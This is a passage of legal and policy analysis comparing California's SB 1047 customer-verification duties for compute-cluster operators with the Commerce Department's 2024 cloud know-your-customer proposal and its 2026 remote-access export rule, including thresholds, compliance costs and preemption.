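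The argument for the Commerce proposal depends on identity checks either producing useful information or making American servers less attractive to hackers. But a skilled group could use a stolen identity, rent from a foreign company, or attack from other people's hacked computers. The proposal would therefore probably have caught careless hackers more often than the intelligence services that worried the government most.

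Even driving hackers to foreign servers might have helped, because American intelligence agencies have more legal freedom to monitor foreigners' communications abroad than to search servers at home. But a foreign provider may ignore an American subpoena. The bureau does not weigh these effects against each other in its background section.

### From hacking to AI training

In 2023, Executive Order 14110 extended the concern about hacking to include AI. The bureau said in its notice that foreign malicious actors could use large-scale computing to train models that would "assist or automate" their attacks.

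The hackers described in the rest of the notice rent cheap servers for short periods and then abandon them, so they seem unlikely to train a large model, which costs tens of millions of dollars and takes weeks or months. A criminal group that wanted help from AI would be more likely to use an existing model. A foreign government could afford to train its own, but it might do so through a reputable company with no history of hacking.

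The training report had a different purpose from the identity check. An identity record would help investigators after an attack, while the government would learn from a training report about a potentially dangerous model before it existed. The proposal did not limit the report to customers suspected of hacking, so it would have covered a respected French laboratory as well as a front company for a spy agency.

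The requirement that a reportable model be useful for hacking might not have excluded many models. Under the interim test in Order 14110, any model that met the thresholds for operations and cluster size was presumed to be useful for hacking. If Commerce had kept that test, the reports would have amounted to a list of the largest foreign training runs on American clouds.

The Commerce proposal also did not cover an easier route, in which a foreign hacker subscribes to an American company's finished model and asks it for help. The model's developer would not have been an IaaS provider for that sale, because the hacker would be buying access to a model rather than to a machine that could run software of their choice. SB 1047 came closer to addressing this problem because it required developers to take reasonable care to put safeguards on covered models.

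### What each purpose left out

The table compares the two stated purposes using four possible events.

| Event | Within SB 1047's purpose? | Within the Commerce proposal's purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign hacker rents one server and steals a manufacturer's designs | No | Yes |
| A US laboratory's covered model gives precise instructions for an attack that does $1 billion of damage to California's power grid | Yes | No, unless a foreign attacker also used a rented American server |
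| A French laboratory's covered model helps someone make a biological weapon that kills many people | Yes | No, unless the model was also useful for hacking |
| A Chinese company trains a harmless chatbot on rented American chips | No | No |

Each proposal would have collected some information outside its purpose. If a Chinese company used enough computing to train a chatbot, SB 1047 would have required a California operator to identify the company, and the Commerce proposal's interim test would have made the training reportable. Neither proposal would have required the provider to turn the company away.

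Some duties fit their stated purposes poorly. A seven-year log of every login would do little to help a cluster operator prepare for a dangerous model, though it might help after a theft. The federal report had to include the type of AI chip, which does little to show whether a customer plans to hack anyone. That information is more useful to a government trying to learn how foreign developers get restricted chips.

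### Renting what China could not buy

Raimondo described this use of the proposal to Reuters in late January 2024. She said the United States could not let China or other unwanted users train models on American clouds, and pointed out that the chips covered by export controls were in American data centers.

The official announcement, a Bureau of Industry and Security press release of 29 January 2024, gave a different account. It does not mention China, and it quotes Under Secretary Alan Estevez, who ran the bureau, as saying that the rule "puts foreign malicious cyber actors on notice". A government can worry about both hackers and rivals, but the two concerns call for different rules.

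A rule meant to keep chips from Chinese developers would need to reach Chinese companies that rented from non-American providers, but it would not need to cover a French web shop or a laboratory in an allied country. The 2024 proposal covered the shop and the laboratory, but a Chinese company could have avoided it by renting from a Singaporean firm that owned its own Nvidia chips.

This gap later became a political issue because of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Megaspeed supplies computing power to Chinese companies from chips in Southeast Asian data centers, some of them in Malaysia. Investigators also suspect it of diverting chips into China. The Commerce proposal would have covered only American providers and foreign resellers of their services,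 so it would not have applied to such a company if it rented out its own machines.

### Identifying a customer and refusing one

Egan and Heim wanted identity checks for computing to work as they do in banking, where a check can lead to a refusal because other laws specify whom the bank must refuse. For example, a bank must block a transaction if the customer's name is on a sanctions list.

There was no general prohibition to enforce against Chinese companies that rented chips. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in January 2009 that its export regulations did not cover providing cloud computing capacity. The bureau reaffirmed this in 2014. A company in Beijing could therefore rent a chip that would have needed an export license if the seller had shipped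 it there.

The Commerce proposal would not have prohibited a Chinese laboratory from training a very large model on an American provider's machines. If the rule had been finalized and a provider had discovered such a plan in 2025, it would have had to verify the laboratory's identity and file a report within 15 days, but it could have continued serving the laboratory. Commerce could have imposed special measures if the laboratory had a record of hacking, or opened a separate review of the transaction.

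The reports could still have helped the government write a ban. In 2024 it had no systematic record of how much computing Chinese developers rented from American companies, or through which resellers. With that information, it could have set a sensible threshold and estimated how much business American providers would lose, or decided that the problem was too small to need a ban.

### Earlier controls on remote access

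The government pursued the export-control aim through chip sales, over which it already had authority. It attached conditions about customers to those sales, so a data center would have to accept the conditions to get its hardware.

An early version of this approach was a voluntary program for foreign data centers that took effect in October 2024. It let approved operators receive American chips without a separate license for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the bureau might require applicants to describe their customers in detail.

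In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went further with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a worldwide set of controls on advanced chips and some model weights. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, some buyers had to certify that they would not transfer chips, or rent out access to them as infrastructure as a service (IaaS), to countries not on an approved list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework.

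In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened a control on physical chips by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licenses for certain chips bound for China and Macau. One condition was that the recipient use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). Unlike the 2024 proposal, this condition required the recipient to use the customer check to keep prohibited parties out.

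Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 to address the gap by extending export controls to remote access. By mid-November 2026 the bill had passed the House but had not become law.

### The November 2026 rule

The Commerce Department acted without waiting for the bill. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 and added section 744.24 to the export regulations. Sellers now need a license to export advanced AI chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China,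 Iran and North Korea.

Sellers already needed a license to ship such chips to companies from these countries, even if the chips were going somewhere else. The new rule, which the bureau calls a "logical extension" of the old one, applies the same test to the customers of the data center that receives the chips. The bureau will consider applications case by case, so the rule does not ban all such rentals, but Commerce can now refuse a rental in advance.

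*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, says the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting around chip restrictions by using data centers in third countries. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official replacement for the term "artificial intelligence". The press release also says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation.

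The rule lists dangers that the 2024 proposals also addressed, including weapons of mass destruction (SB 1047) and cyber-espionage (the Commerce proposal). But the rule selects customers by where they are headquartered, so an American or French laboratory that trained an equally dangerous model would not need a license under section 744.24.

Commerce based its 2024 proposal on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and sought public comment before the proposal could take effect. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the department instead relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose the new rule without prior notice and comment. It is accepting comments on the new rule until 19 January 2027.

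### How large the new threshold is

A volume of computing is significant under the new rule if it exceeds 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The H100 performs about 990 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,840.

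The calculation gives nearly the same answer for 8-bit numbers, because the H100 processes them twice as fast but each has half as many bits (1,979 × 8 = 15,832). The export regulations also exclude the sparsity shortcut from TPP. TPP therefore avoids the uncertainty about how many chips made up SB 1047's minimum cluster.

| | SB 1047 | Commerce proposal, 2024 | Remote-access rule, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
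| Customers of concern | Anyone using enough computing to train a covered model | Foreign persons | Companies with headquarters, or a parent's headquarters, in an arms-embargoed country or Macau |
| Size threshold | A cluster of 25,000 to 100,000 H100s, and enough use to train a covered model | None for identity checks; not yet set for training reports | Access to about 760 H100s |
| Main consequence | Operator checks the customer and keeps records | Provider checks the customer and reports large training runs | Supplier needs a license, which Commerce may refuse |

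The new threshold is 33 to 130 times smaller than California's minimum cluster, but they measure different things. SB 1047 counted the whole installation, including machines the customer never used, while the 2026 rule counts only the computing that a data center provides to companies from the listed countries. A huge data center can rent those companies 500 H100s without a license under section 744.24, but a small one needs a license to rent them 1,000.

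At 40 percent utilization, 760 H100s would take about ten and a half years to perform 10^26 operations. In one year they would perform about 9.5×10^24, just under the European Union's threshold of 10^25. Renting them for that year at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $13 million. The rule therefore applies to developers with far smaller budgets than those SB 1047 was aimed at.

The threshold measures capacity, so it applies no matter how long the customer keeps the chips. A Chinese company that rented 2,000 H100s for a weekend would exceed it, though it could perform only a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations in that time. A capacity threshold avoids SB 1047's problem of choosing a counting period, but it covers short jobs that could not produce a large model.

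It is unclear whether the threshold applies to each Chinese company separately or to all of them combined. If a data center operator rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies, their combined use exceeds 12 million TPP but neither company's does. The rule's summary refers to computing supplied to "companies", while its detailed explanation refers to "an entity". A cautious operator would add the two together.

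*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a guide to the rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the threshold can apply across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources and work as a whole. The firm expects the method of adding sites together to be a main subject of public comments. A laboratory might try to stay below the threshold by renting 700 chips from each of ten unconnected data centers. Training one model across them would be slow because the chips must exchange data constantly, but the laboratory could still use them for separate experiments.

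### What a data center must now know

The new rule requires "robust due diligence" on customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. In practice, a data center has to answer several questions about a large customer:

- Where are the headquarters of the customer and its ultimate parent?
- Is the customer using the computing itself or supplying it to someone else?
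- How much computing do companies from the listed countries use, across all linked sites?
- What is the computing for?

The last question matters because the license requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, which the bureau considers less dangerous. These systems choose the products or posts an online shop or social network displays. A data center relying on the exemption needs a way to tell a recommender from a large language model, and it faces the same difficulty as a provider trying to recognize training from outside.

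The new rule's ownership test also differs from the one in the 2024 proposal, which was based on whether any individual had substantial control or at least a 25 percent stake. Suppose a Chinese company with thousands of small shareholders sets up a Delaware subsidiary that rents 5,000 H100s in Malaysia. The subsidiary might have passed as an American customer under the 2024 proposal, because no individual owned enough of it. It would not pass under the new rule, because its parent is headquartered in China.

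Much of this work now begins before the data center opens. A company selling chips to a data center must consider who will use it, because the license requirement depends on what the seller knows at the time of the sale. If the data center takes on large Chinese customers later, its owner or operator may have to get a license. Data centers already serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

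A data center still has to find out who its customers really are. A company wanting to hide a Chinese parent could use a chain of firms in other countries, much as it could have hidden its beneficial owners under the 2024 proposal. But the financial risk has changed, because a data center that misidentifies a customer could lose access to the chips its business depends on.

### Chips in American data centers

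The new rule appears to leave out the chips that Raimondo was talking about in 2024. Its detailed explanation refers to data centers "wherever located", but its license requirement applies only to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. Nvidia's sale of chips to a data center in Virginia would not normally fall into any of these categories. The rule's summary refers to "overseas data centers", and its background section describes the aim as controlling computing power in foreign data centers.

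If that reading is right, a Chinese company can still rent thousands of H100s in Virginia without anyone needing a license under section 744.24. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule "materially narrows" the bureau's old position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it. The Remote Access Security Act could close the remaining gap by giving Commerce authority over remote access itself.

The 2024 proposal would have covered that customer in Virginia, though only with an identity check and a report on any large training run.

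## Where a provider would have done the work twice

A provider that rented a large American cluster to a French laboratory could have met most of the identification duties in both proposals with one form and one check. But two authorities could each have penalized it for the same mistake.

### From first contact to closed account

Suppose both texts had taken effect as written and Commerce had kept the interim test in Order 14110. A French laboratory wants to use 2×10^26 operations to train a model, at a cost well over $100 million, on a cluster in a single California data center. The provider owns the cluster and rents it out as IaaS, so both texts apply to the provider. Some months later the laboratory places a second order, and eventually closes its account.

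| Step | SB 1047 | Commerce proposal | Work for the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write down procedures | Policies for large customers | Customer identification program | One manual |
| Take the laboratory's details | Includes business purpose | Includes owners and places of use | One form |
| Verify them before opening the account | No check yet | Required | The federal standard settles it |
| Ask about training | Required | Needed for the training report | One question, two conclusions |
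| Report the contract | Not required | Within 15 days | Separate federal work |
| Be able to stop the machines | Required | Not required | Separate state work |
| Log each access | Required | Required | One log |
| Certify the program every year | Not required | Required | Separate federal work |
| Accept a second order | Validate and assess again | Recheck periodically; report any new training | One check, plus a federal report |
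| Close the account | Keep records for seven years | Keep them for two years after closure | The later date settles it |

The shared steps were compatible because each text set a minimum. The provider could have asked the laboratory for more information than California's bill required in order to satisfy the Commerce proposal, and neither text set a deadline for deleting any of it. The Commerce proposal also set no interval for its periodic checks, so the provider could have scheduled one just before the second order and counted it toward California's requirement too.

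A provider could have asked a laboratory one question about training for both SB 1047 and the Commerce proposal, but it would have had to assess the answer separately for each. It would have had to judge what the laboratory intended for SB 1047 and what the transaction could result in for the Commerce proposal. If the laboratory said it had not yet decided between one large model and several small ones, the provider might have recorded no intention under SB 1047 and still have had to report to Commerce.

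The second order could have caused more trouble if the laboratory had used it to fine-tune its first model with 4×10^25 operations. California would have treated the result as a new covered model. The interim federal test had no separate threshold for fine-tuning, so the provider would have needed to know whether Commerce counted the operations already used to train the original.

The federal rule would also have weakened the state bill's privacy clause, which covered only information that an operator would not otherwise collect. Commerce's proposal would have required operators to collect the names and addresses of the laboratory's owners anyway, so the clause would have kept very little about this customer private. It would have protected more of an American laboratory's information.

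The table's separate items are extra work but not duplicated work, because the provider would have done each of them for one authority only.

### Two authorities and one file

A provider that wrote one manual for both sets of rules could still have had it reviewed twice. Commerce and California's attorney general could each have asked for it, and neither would have had to accept the other's view of whether the procedures were good enough.

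If the French laboratory had been a front for another company and had signed up with forged papers, Commerce might still have concluded that the provider followed a sound procedure and had a "reasonable belief" about its customer. That conclusion would not have bound California's attorney general, who could have argued that the provider never obtained the customer's identity. The provider would then have had to defend the same file to both governments, with far more at stake in the federal case.

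A provider that paid a penalty under one set of rules could still have owed one under the other. Proposed section 7.309, as reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, makes the federal penalties "without prejudice to other penalties" available under law, and SB 1047 has a similar provision.

The Stored Communications Act, an older federal statute, might have obstructed both authorities. BSA (2024), a trade association for software companies, argued that the training report would violate the act, which bars providers from giving customer records to "any governmental entity" unless an exception applies. The government normally needs a subpoena, a court order or a warrant, depending on the type of record. BSA was writing about the federal proposal, but its argument applies equally to section 22604, under which the attorney general could obtain records on request,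 because the act also counts state agencies as governmental entities.

BSA also noted that the act allows disclosures made with consent. A provider could have tried to solve the problem for both authorities with a consent clause in its rental contract, but a laboratory might have objected to letting the provider pass on whatever an official requested.

### Commerce's cost estimates

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that its rule would cost affected providers a total of between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because the bureau did not know how many providers there were. The low total comes to about $11,000 for each of the 25 firms in its low count, and the high total comes to about $93,000 for each of 1,837 firms.

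Identity checks account for $77,880 of the low total and $71.5 million of the high one. The bureau based both figures on a cost of about $39 per check, for 20 minutes of an operations manager's time. The low figure covers 20 providers checking 100 new accounts each per year, because the bureau assumed that some of the 25 already had adequate procedures. The high figure covers all 1,837 firms checking 1,000 accounts each.

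By the same estimates, keeping the written program up to date would have cost $97,440 in the low case and $72.8 million in the high case, slightly more than checking customers. If the bureau was right, a provider subject to both texts would have saved more by maintaining one written program for both than by using one form to check customers.

The bureau was careless with some of its figures. It put the government's own cost at $409,200, assuming 500 notifications, with two staff members each spending ten hours on every notification at $102.30 an hour. Those numbers multiply to $1,023,000.

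The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents hosting companies, data centers and domain registrars, thought the estimates were far too low. It cited a 2022 survey by Fenergo, which sells compliance software to banks, in which banks reported that a single customer review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500. The survey is a poor guide to the cost of checking a French shop with a small web server, but a better one for the French laboratory, whose ownership might take weeks to establish. Even at $4,500, a review would cost less than 0.005 percent of a $100 million contract.

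Setting up a program costs more. One coalition member estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million, because existing sign-up systems were built to take payments and cannot check identity documents. A firm renting out 25,000 H100s, the smallest cluster that California's threshold could be read to cover, would take in $1 million every 20 hours at $2 per chip-hour.

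The few companies subject to both sets of duties would therefore have been the ones best able to pay for them. Small hosting firms had good reason to worry about the Commerce proposal, but SB 1047 would not have added to their work.

### What commenters told Commerce

Commerce received nearly 500 comments on its proposal, according to Friedman in *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*. Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud company, raised security concerns. Microsoft asked the department to drop "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements", Friedman (2024) reported in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*.

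Trade groups repeatedly objected that a provider cannot find its foreign customers without checking everyone. CCIA (2024), which represents large technology companies, argued that fear of penalties would lead providers to collect and keep personal information about Americans as well. The rule did not demand this, but it was vague enough about checking Americans that a cautious company might plausibly have done so.

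The groups also said that providers could not supply the information required for the training report. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wrote that providers cannot monitor what customers run on their servers. BSA said more narrowly that many providers limit their own access to customers' data and that contracts often forbid them to look at it. BSA's claim is more convincing, since a provider can at least tell from its own billing when an order is large enough for 10^26 operations.

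Unlike the other trade groups, BSA saw an "important role" for customer checks in AI policy, provided they were aimed at the most capable models. It asked Commerce to separate the AI provisions from the anti-hacking ones and to apply the AI reporting duty only to foreign customers with access to a very large, defined amount of computing, for example 10^26 operations. That is close to the trigger in section 22604. If Commerce had agreed, its rule and SB 1047 would have covered nearly the same foreign laboratories.

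Civil-society groups were more concerned about the stored records. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* warned that large collections of personal data would attract hackers and government demands. The Consumer Choice Center (2024) also warned of breaches and said the rule would make cloud providers liable for the data they had to keep. CCIA said foreign governments might copy the rule and use it to identify dissidents and journalists.

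Many of the objections relied on a September 2023 report by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a group of industry executives who advise the president. As the Internet Infrastructure Coalition quotes it, the committee thought identity checks "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign hackers. It also said nobody had briefed it on any rigorous study of the tradeoffs, so this was an informed opinion from executives whose companies would have borne the cost. Commerce had no such study either, and the bureau admitted it lacked the data to put a value on the rule's benefits.

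Georgetown University's CSET (2024) supported the checks but advised Commerce to refine the details with providers to keep costs down.

### Did anyone notice the overlap?

The overlap between SB 1047 and the Commerce proposal is largely an inference from their texts. The bureau wrote in its notice that the rule "does not duplicate or conflict with any Federal rules", but the small-business impact law it was following requires agencies to check for overlap only with federal rules, and Senator Wiener had not yet introduced SB 1047.

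The bill had been before the Legislature for more than two months when comments closed, but the comments from the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, CCIA and BSA do not mention it. The closest is CCIA's complaint that the proposal would conflict with a "growing patchwork" of privacy laws, which sixteen states had by then. Those laws restrict what data companies may collect, whereas section 22604 would have required them to collect it. Other comments in the large docket may have mentioned the bill.

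Most of the argument over California's SB 1047 was about developers' duties. The Electronic Frontier Foundation did attack the customer checks in its March 2024 letter, and civil-society groups made much the same complaint about years of stored personal information to Commerce a month later. On the other side, the Future of Life Institute and the Assembly's privacy committee focused on reassuring open-source developers about shutdowns.

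### A provider with a federal exemption

Even with an exemption from the federal identification program, the provider would have had to collect nearly all the same information about the French laboratory. Section 7.306 would still have required the training report, which repeated most of the identification record.

The exemption would not have affected the state duty, because Section 22604 makes no exception for companies that a federal agency has excused. The exemption would have saved the provider work on other foreign customers, such as the French shop, whose identities neither text would then have required it to check.

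Trade groups doubted that many companies would apply for an exemption. The proposal set no deadline for a decision, offered no appeal and let Commerce revoke an exemption "at any time". The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also pointed out that an abuse program had to consider suspicious identity evidence as a warning sign, which makes little sense unless the provider collects identity evidence.

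The Institute for Security and Technology saw more promise in the idea. Its *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* describes a study, carried out with the Cyber Threat Alliance, of how providers might build such programs together through a consortium. A consortium could have spread the cost of detecting hackers, but it would not have helped with either text's duties concerning large training runs.

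### The clauses on other laws

Section 22608 of SB 1047 makes the bill's duties "cumulative with any other duties or obligations", so a provider could not have defended itself against the attorney general by showing that it had complied with Commerce's rule. Section 22609 provides that the chapter does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". The US Constitution already makes valid federal law prevail over state law, so Section 22609 adds little beyond making clear, with the words "to the extent", that if one duty were preempted, the others would survive.

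If Newsom had signed SB 1047, no provider would yet have had to do the work twice. The bill would ordinarily have taken effect on 1 January 2025, when the Commerce rule was still a proposal. A proposed rule has no legal force, so it could not have preempted section 22604, and cluster operators would have had only the state duties to meet. Commerce expected to require compliance within a year of publishing a final rule, but it has not published one.

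The Stored Communications Act, however, was already in force. If BSA's reading of it is right, the part of section 22604 it was most likely to preempt was the attorney general's power to get customer records on request. The attorney general could probably have used a subpoena instead, since the act lets states get basic customer details with a subpoena authorized by state law. The state would have needed a court order or a warrant for more sensitive records.

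### Would a final rule have displaced section 22604?

A federal regulation can displace state law if it contains a clause preempting that law, if nobody can obey both, or if the state law obstructs the federal government's goals. The proposed rule contained no preemption clause, and the provider in the example could have obeyed both texts, so only the third ground could apply.

The bureau stated in its notice that the rule had no federalism implications that called for a formal statement, which would have made it harder to argue that the rule preempted state law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no deference to the Food and Drug Administration's view that its labeling rule preempted state law, partly because the agency had given an assurance, when it proposed the rule, that the rule would not do so.

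Courts are quicker to find that a state has interfered with federal policy when the subject is foreign affairs. The leading decision is *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000). Massachusetts had restricted its agencies' purchases from companies that did business with Burma, and Congress then passed its own sanctions and let the president adjust them. The Supreme Court struck down the state law, reasoning that the president could not bargain with Burma over sanctions if a state kept its own in place. The fact that some companies could comply with both laws did not change the result.

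A provider could have used part of that reasoning. Order 13984 directed Commerce to avoid undue burdens and let it exempt providers with good security, so the provider could have argued that state identity checks on an exempted provider would upset a balance the president had chosen. The argument is respectable but fairly weak, because section 22604 named no country and put no pressure on any foreign government. It treated a French laboratory the same as one in San Francisco and would not have reduced the president's ability to bar foreign hackers from American servers.

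*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) has more similar facts, because it also involved a California disclosure law. The state required insurers doing business there to disclose insurance policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs make claims. Meanwhile, the president had made agreements with Germany, Austria and France that relied on voluntary settlements through an international commission. The Court ruled 5–4 that California's law conflicted with the president's policy.

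The French laboratory's provider had no comparable agreement to cite, but one could have come about through the international system BSA suggested, in which developers would report their computing to their home governments and the governments would share the information. If the president had promised France that its laboratories would report only to the French government, a separate Californian demand for the same laboratory's records would have looked much more like the law in *Garamendi*. California could have replied that its interest was stronger this time, since a covered model might cause a disaster in the state, whereas the insurance law dealt with events in Europe half a century earlier.

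SB 1047's effect on business outside California raises a different constitutional problem, which would have existed even without a federal rule. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), farmers challenged a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces. Nearly all the pigs lived in other states. The Court upheld the ban and rejected the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it changes how people do business elsewhere.

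*Ross* would have helped California less than it first appears. The pork law applied to sales in California, and the Court distinguished it from laws that directly regulate out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state. Section 22604 did not require any connection to California, so it could have applied to a Texas company renting a cluster in Virginia to the French laboratory, even though no part of the deal would have taken place in California. A court would probably have avoided this problem by reading a connection requirement into the section, because California's courts presume that state statutes do not apply to conduct elsewhere. *Ross* also concerned trade between states, while the contract with the French laboratory would have been foreign trade.

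A preemption claim would have depended on the federal rule being valid, which the trade groups doubted. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that IEEPA gave Commerce no power over purely domestic transactions or over the transmission of information across borders. The first objection hardly applies to a French customer. The second is more serious for services that mainly pass on data, such as proxies, than for the rental of AI chips. The coalition also argued that Commerce could not set the technical conditions for a reportable model without first seeking comments. If a court had agreed, the training report requirement would have had no working threshold, but section 22604 would have been unaffected.

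On balance, a final Commerce rule would probably have left section 22604 standing for a cluster in California.

### Drafting that could have prevented the duplication

The simplest remedy was a deemed-compliance clause, which treats a company that has obeyed one law as having obeyed another. SB 1047 could have said that an operator who verified a customer's identity under a federal program had met the state's duties to obtain and validate that customer's identifying information. The operator would still have had to ask about the customer's purpose and plans. The clause would not have applied to American customers, whose identities the federal program did not verify, so it would not have left a gap in the state's coverage.

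California used this approach a year later in SB 53, which lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate federal rules on reporting AI incidents. A developer that declares it will follow a designated rule counts as complying with the state's reporting duty.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition proposed a different form of deemed compliance to Commerce, under which providers could treat a customer as American if it signed up from an American IP address, gave an American billing address or certified that it was American. This would have saved a great deal of work, but a foreign hacker can get an American IP address within minutes by renting a proxy. The coalition's other suggestions included exempting services sold mainly to individuals and small businesses, which are the services a hacker with one cheap server would use. These suggestions would have left SB 1047's duties unchanged.

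BSA proposed that foreign customers report their own large training runs, with the provider only checking that they had done so. This is attractive in the French laboratory's case because the laboratory knows its own security history and the Stored Communications Act does not stop a customer from disclosing its own records. The provider could also have put the receipt from Commerce in its Californian file as evidence of what the laboratory intended. But a laboratory with something to hide might not report, and the provider would again have to judge from the size of the order.

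Supervision is harder to merge than paperwork, because under a deemed-compliance clause someone must decide whether the provider complied with the federal program. If the attorney general could decide that independently, the provider would still have faced two investigations, and a flaw in its federal program would also have violated state law. The Legislature could have avoided this by accepting the provider's yearly federal certification unless Commerce had found a shortcoming, but California would then have depended on how thorough Commerce's review was.
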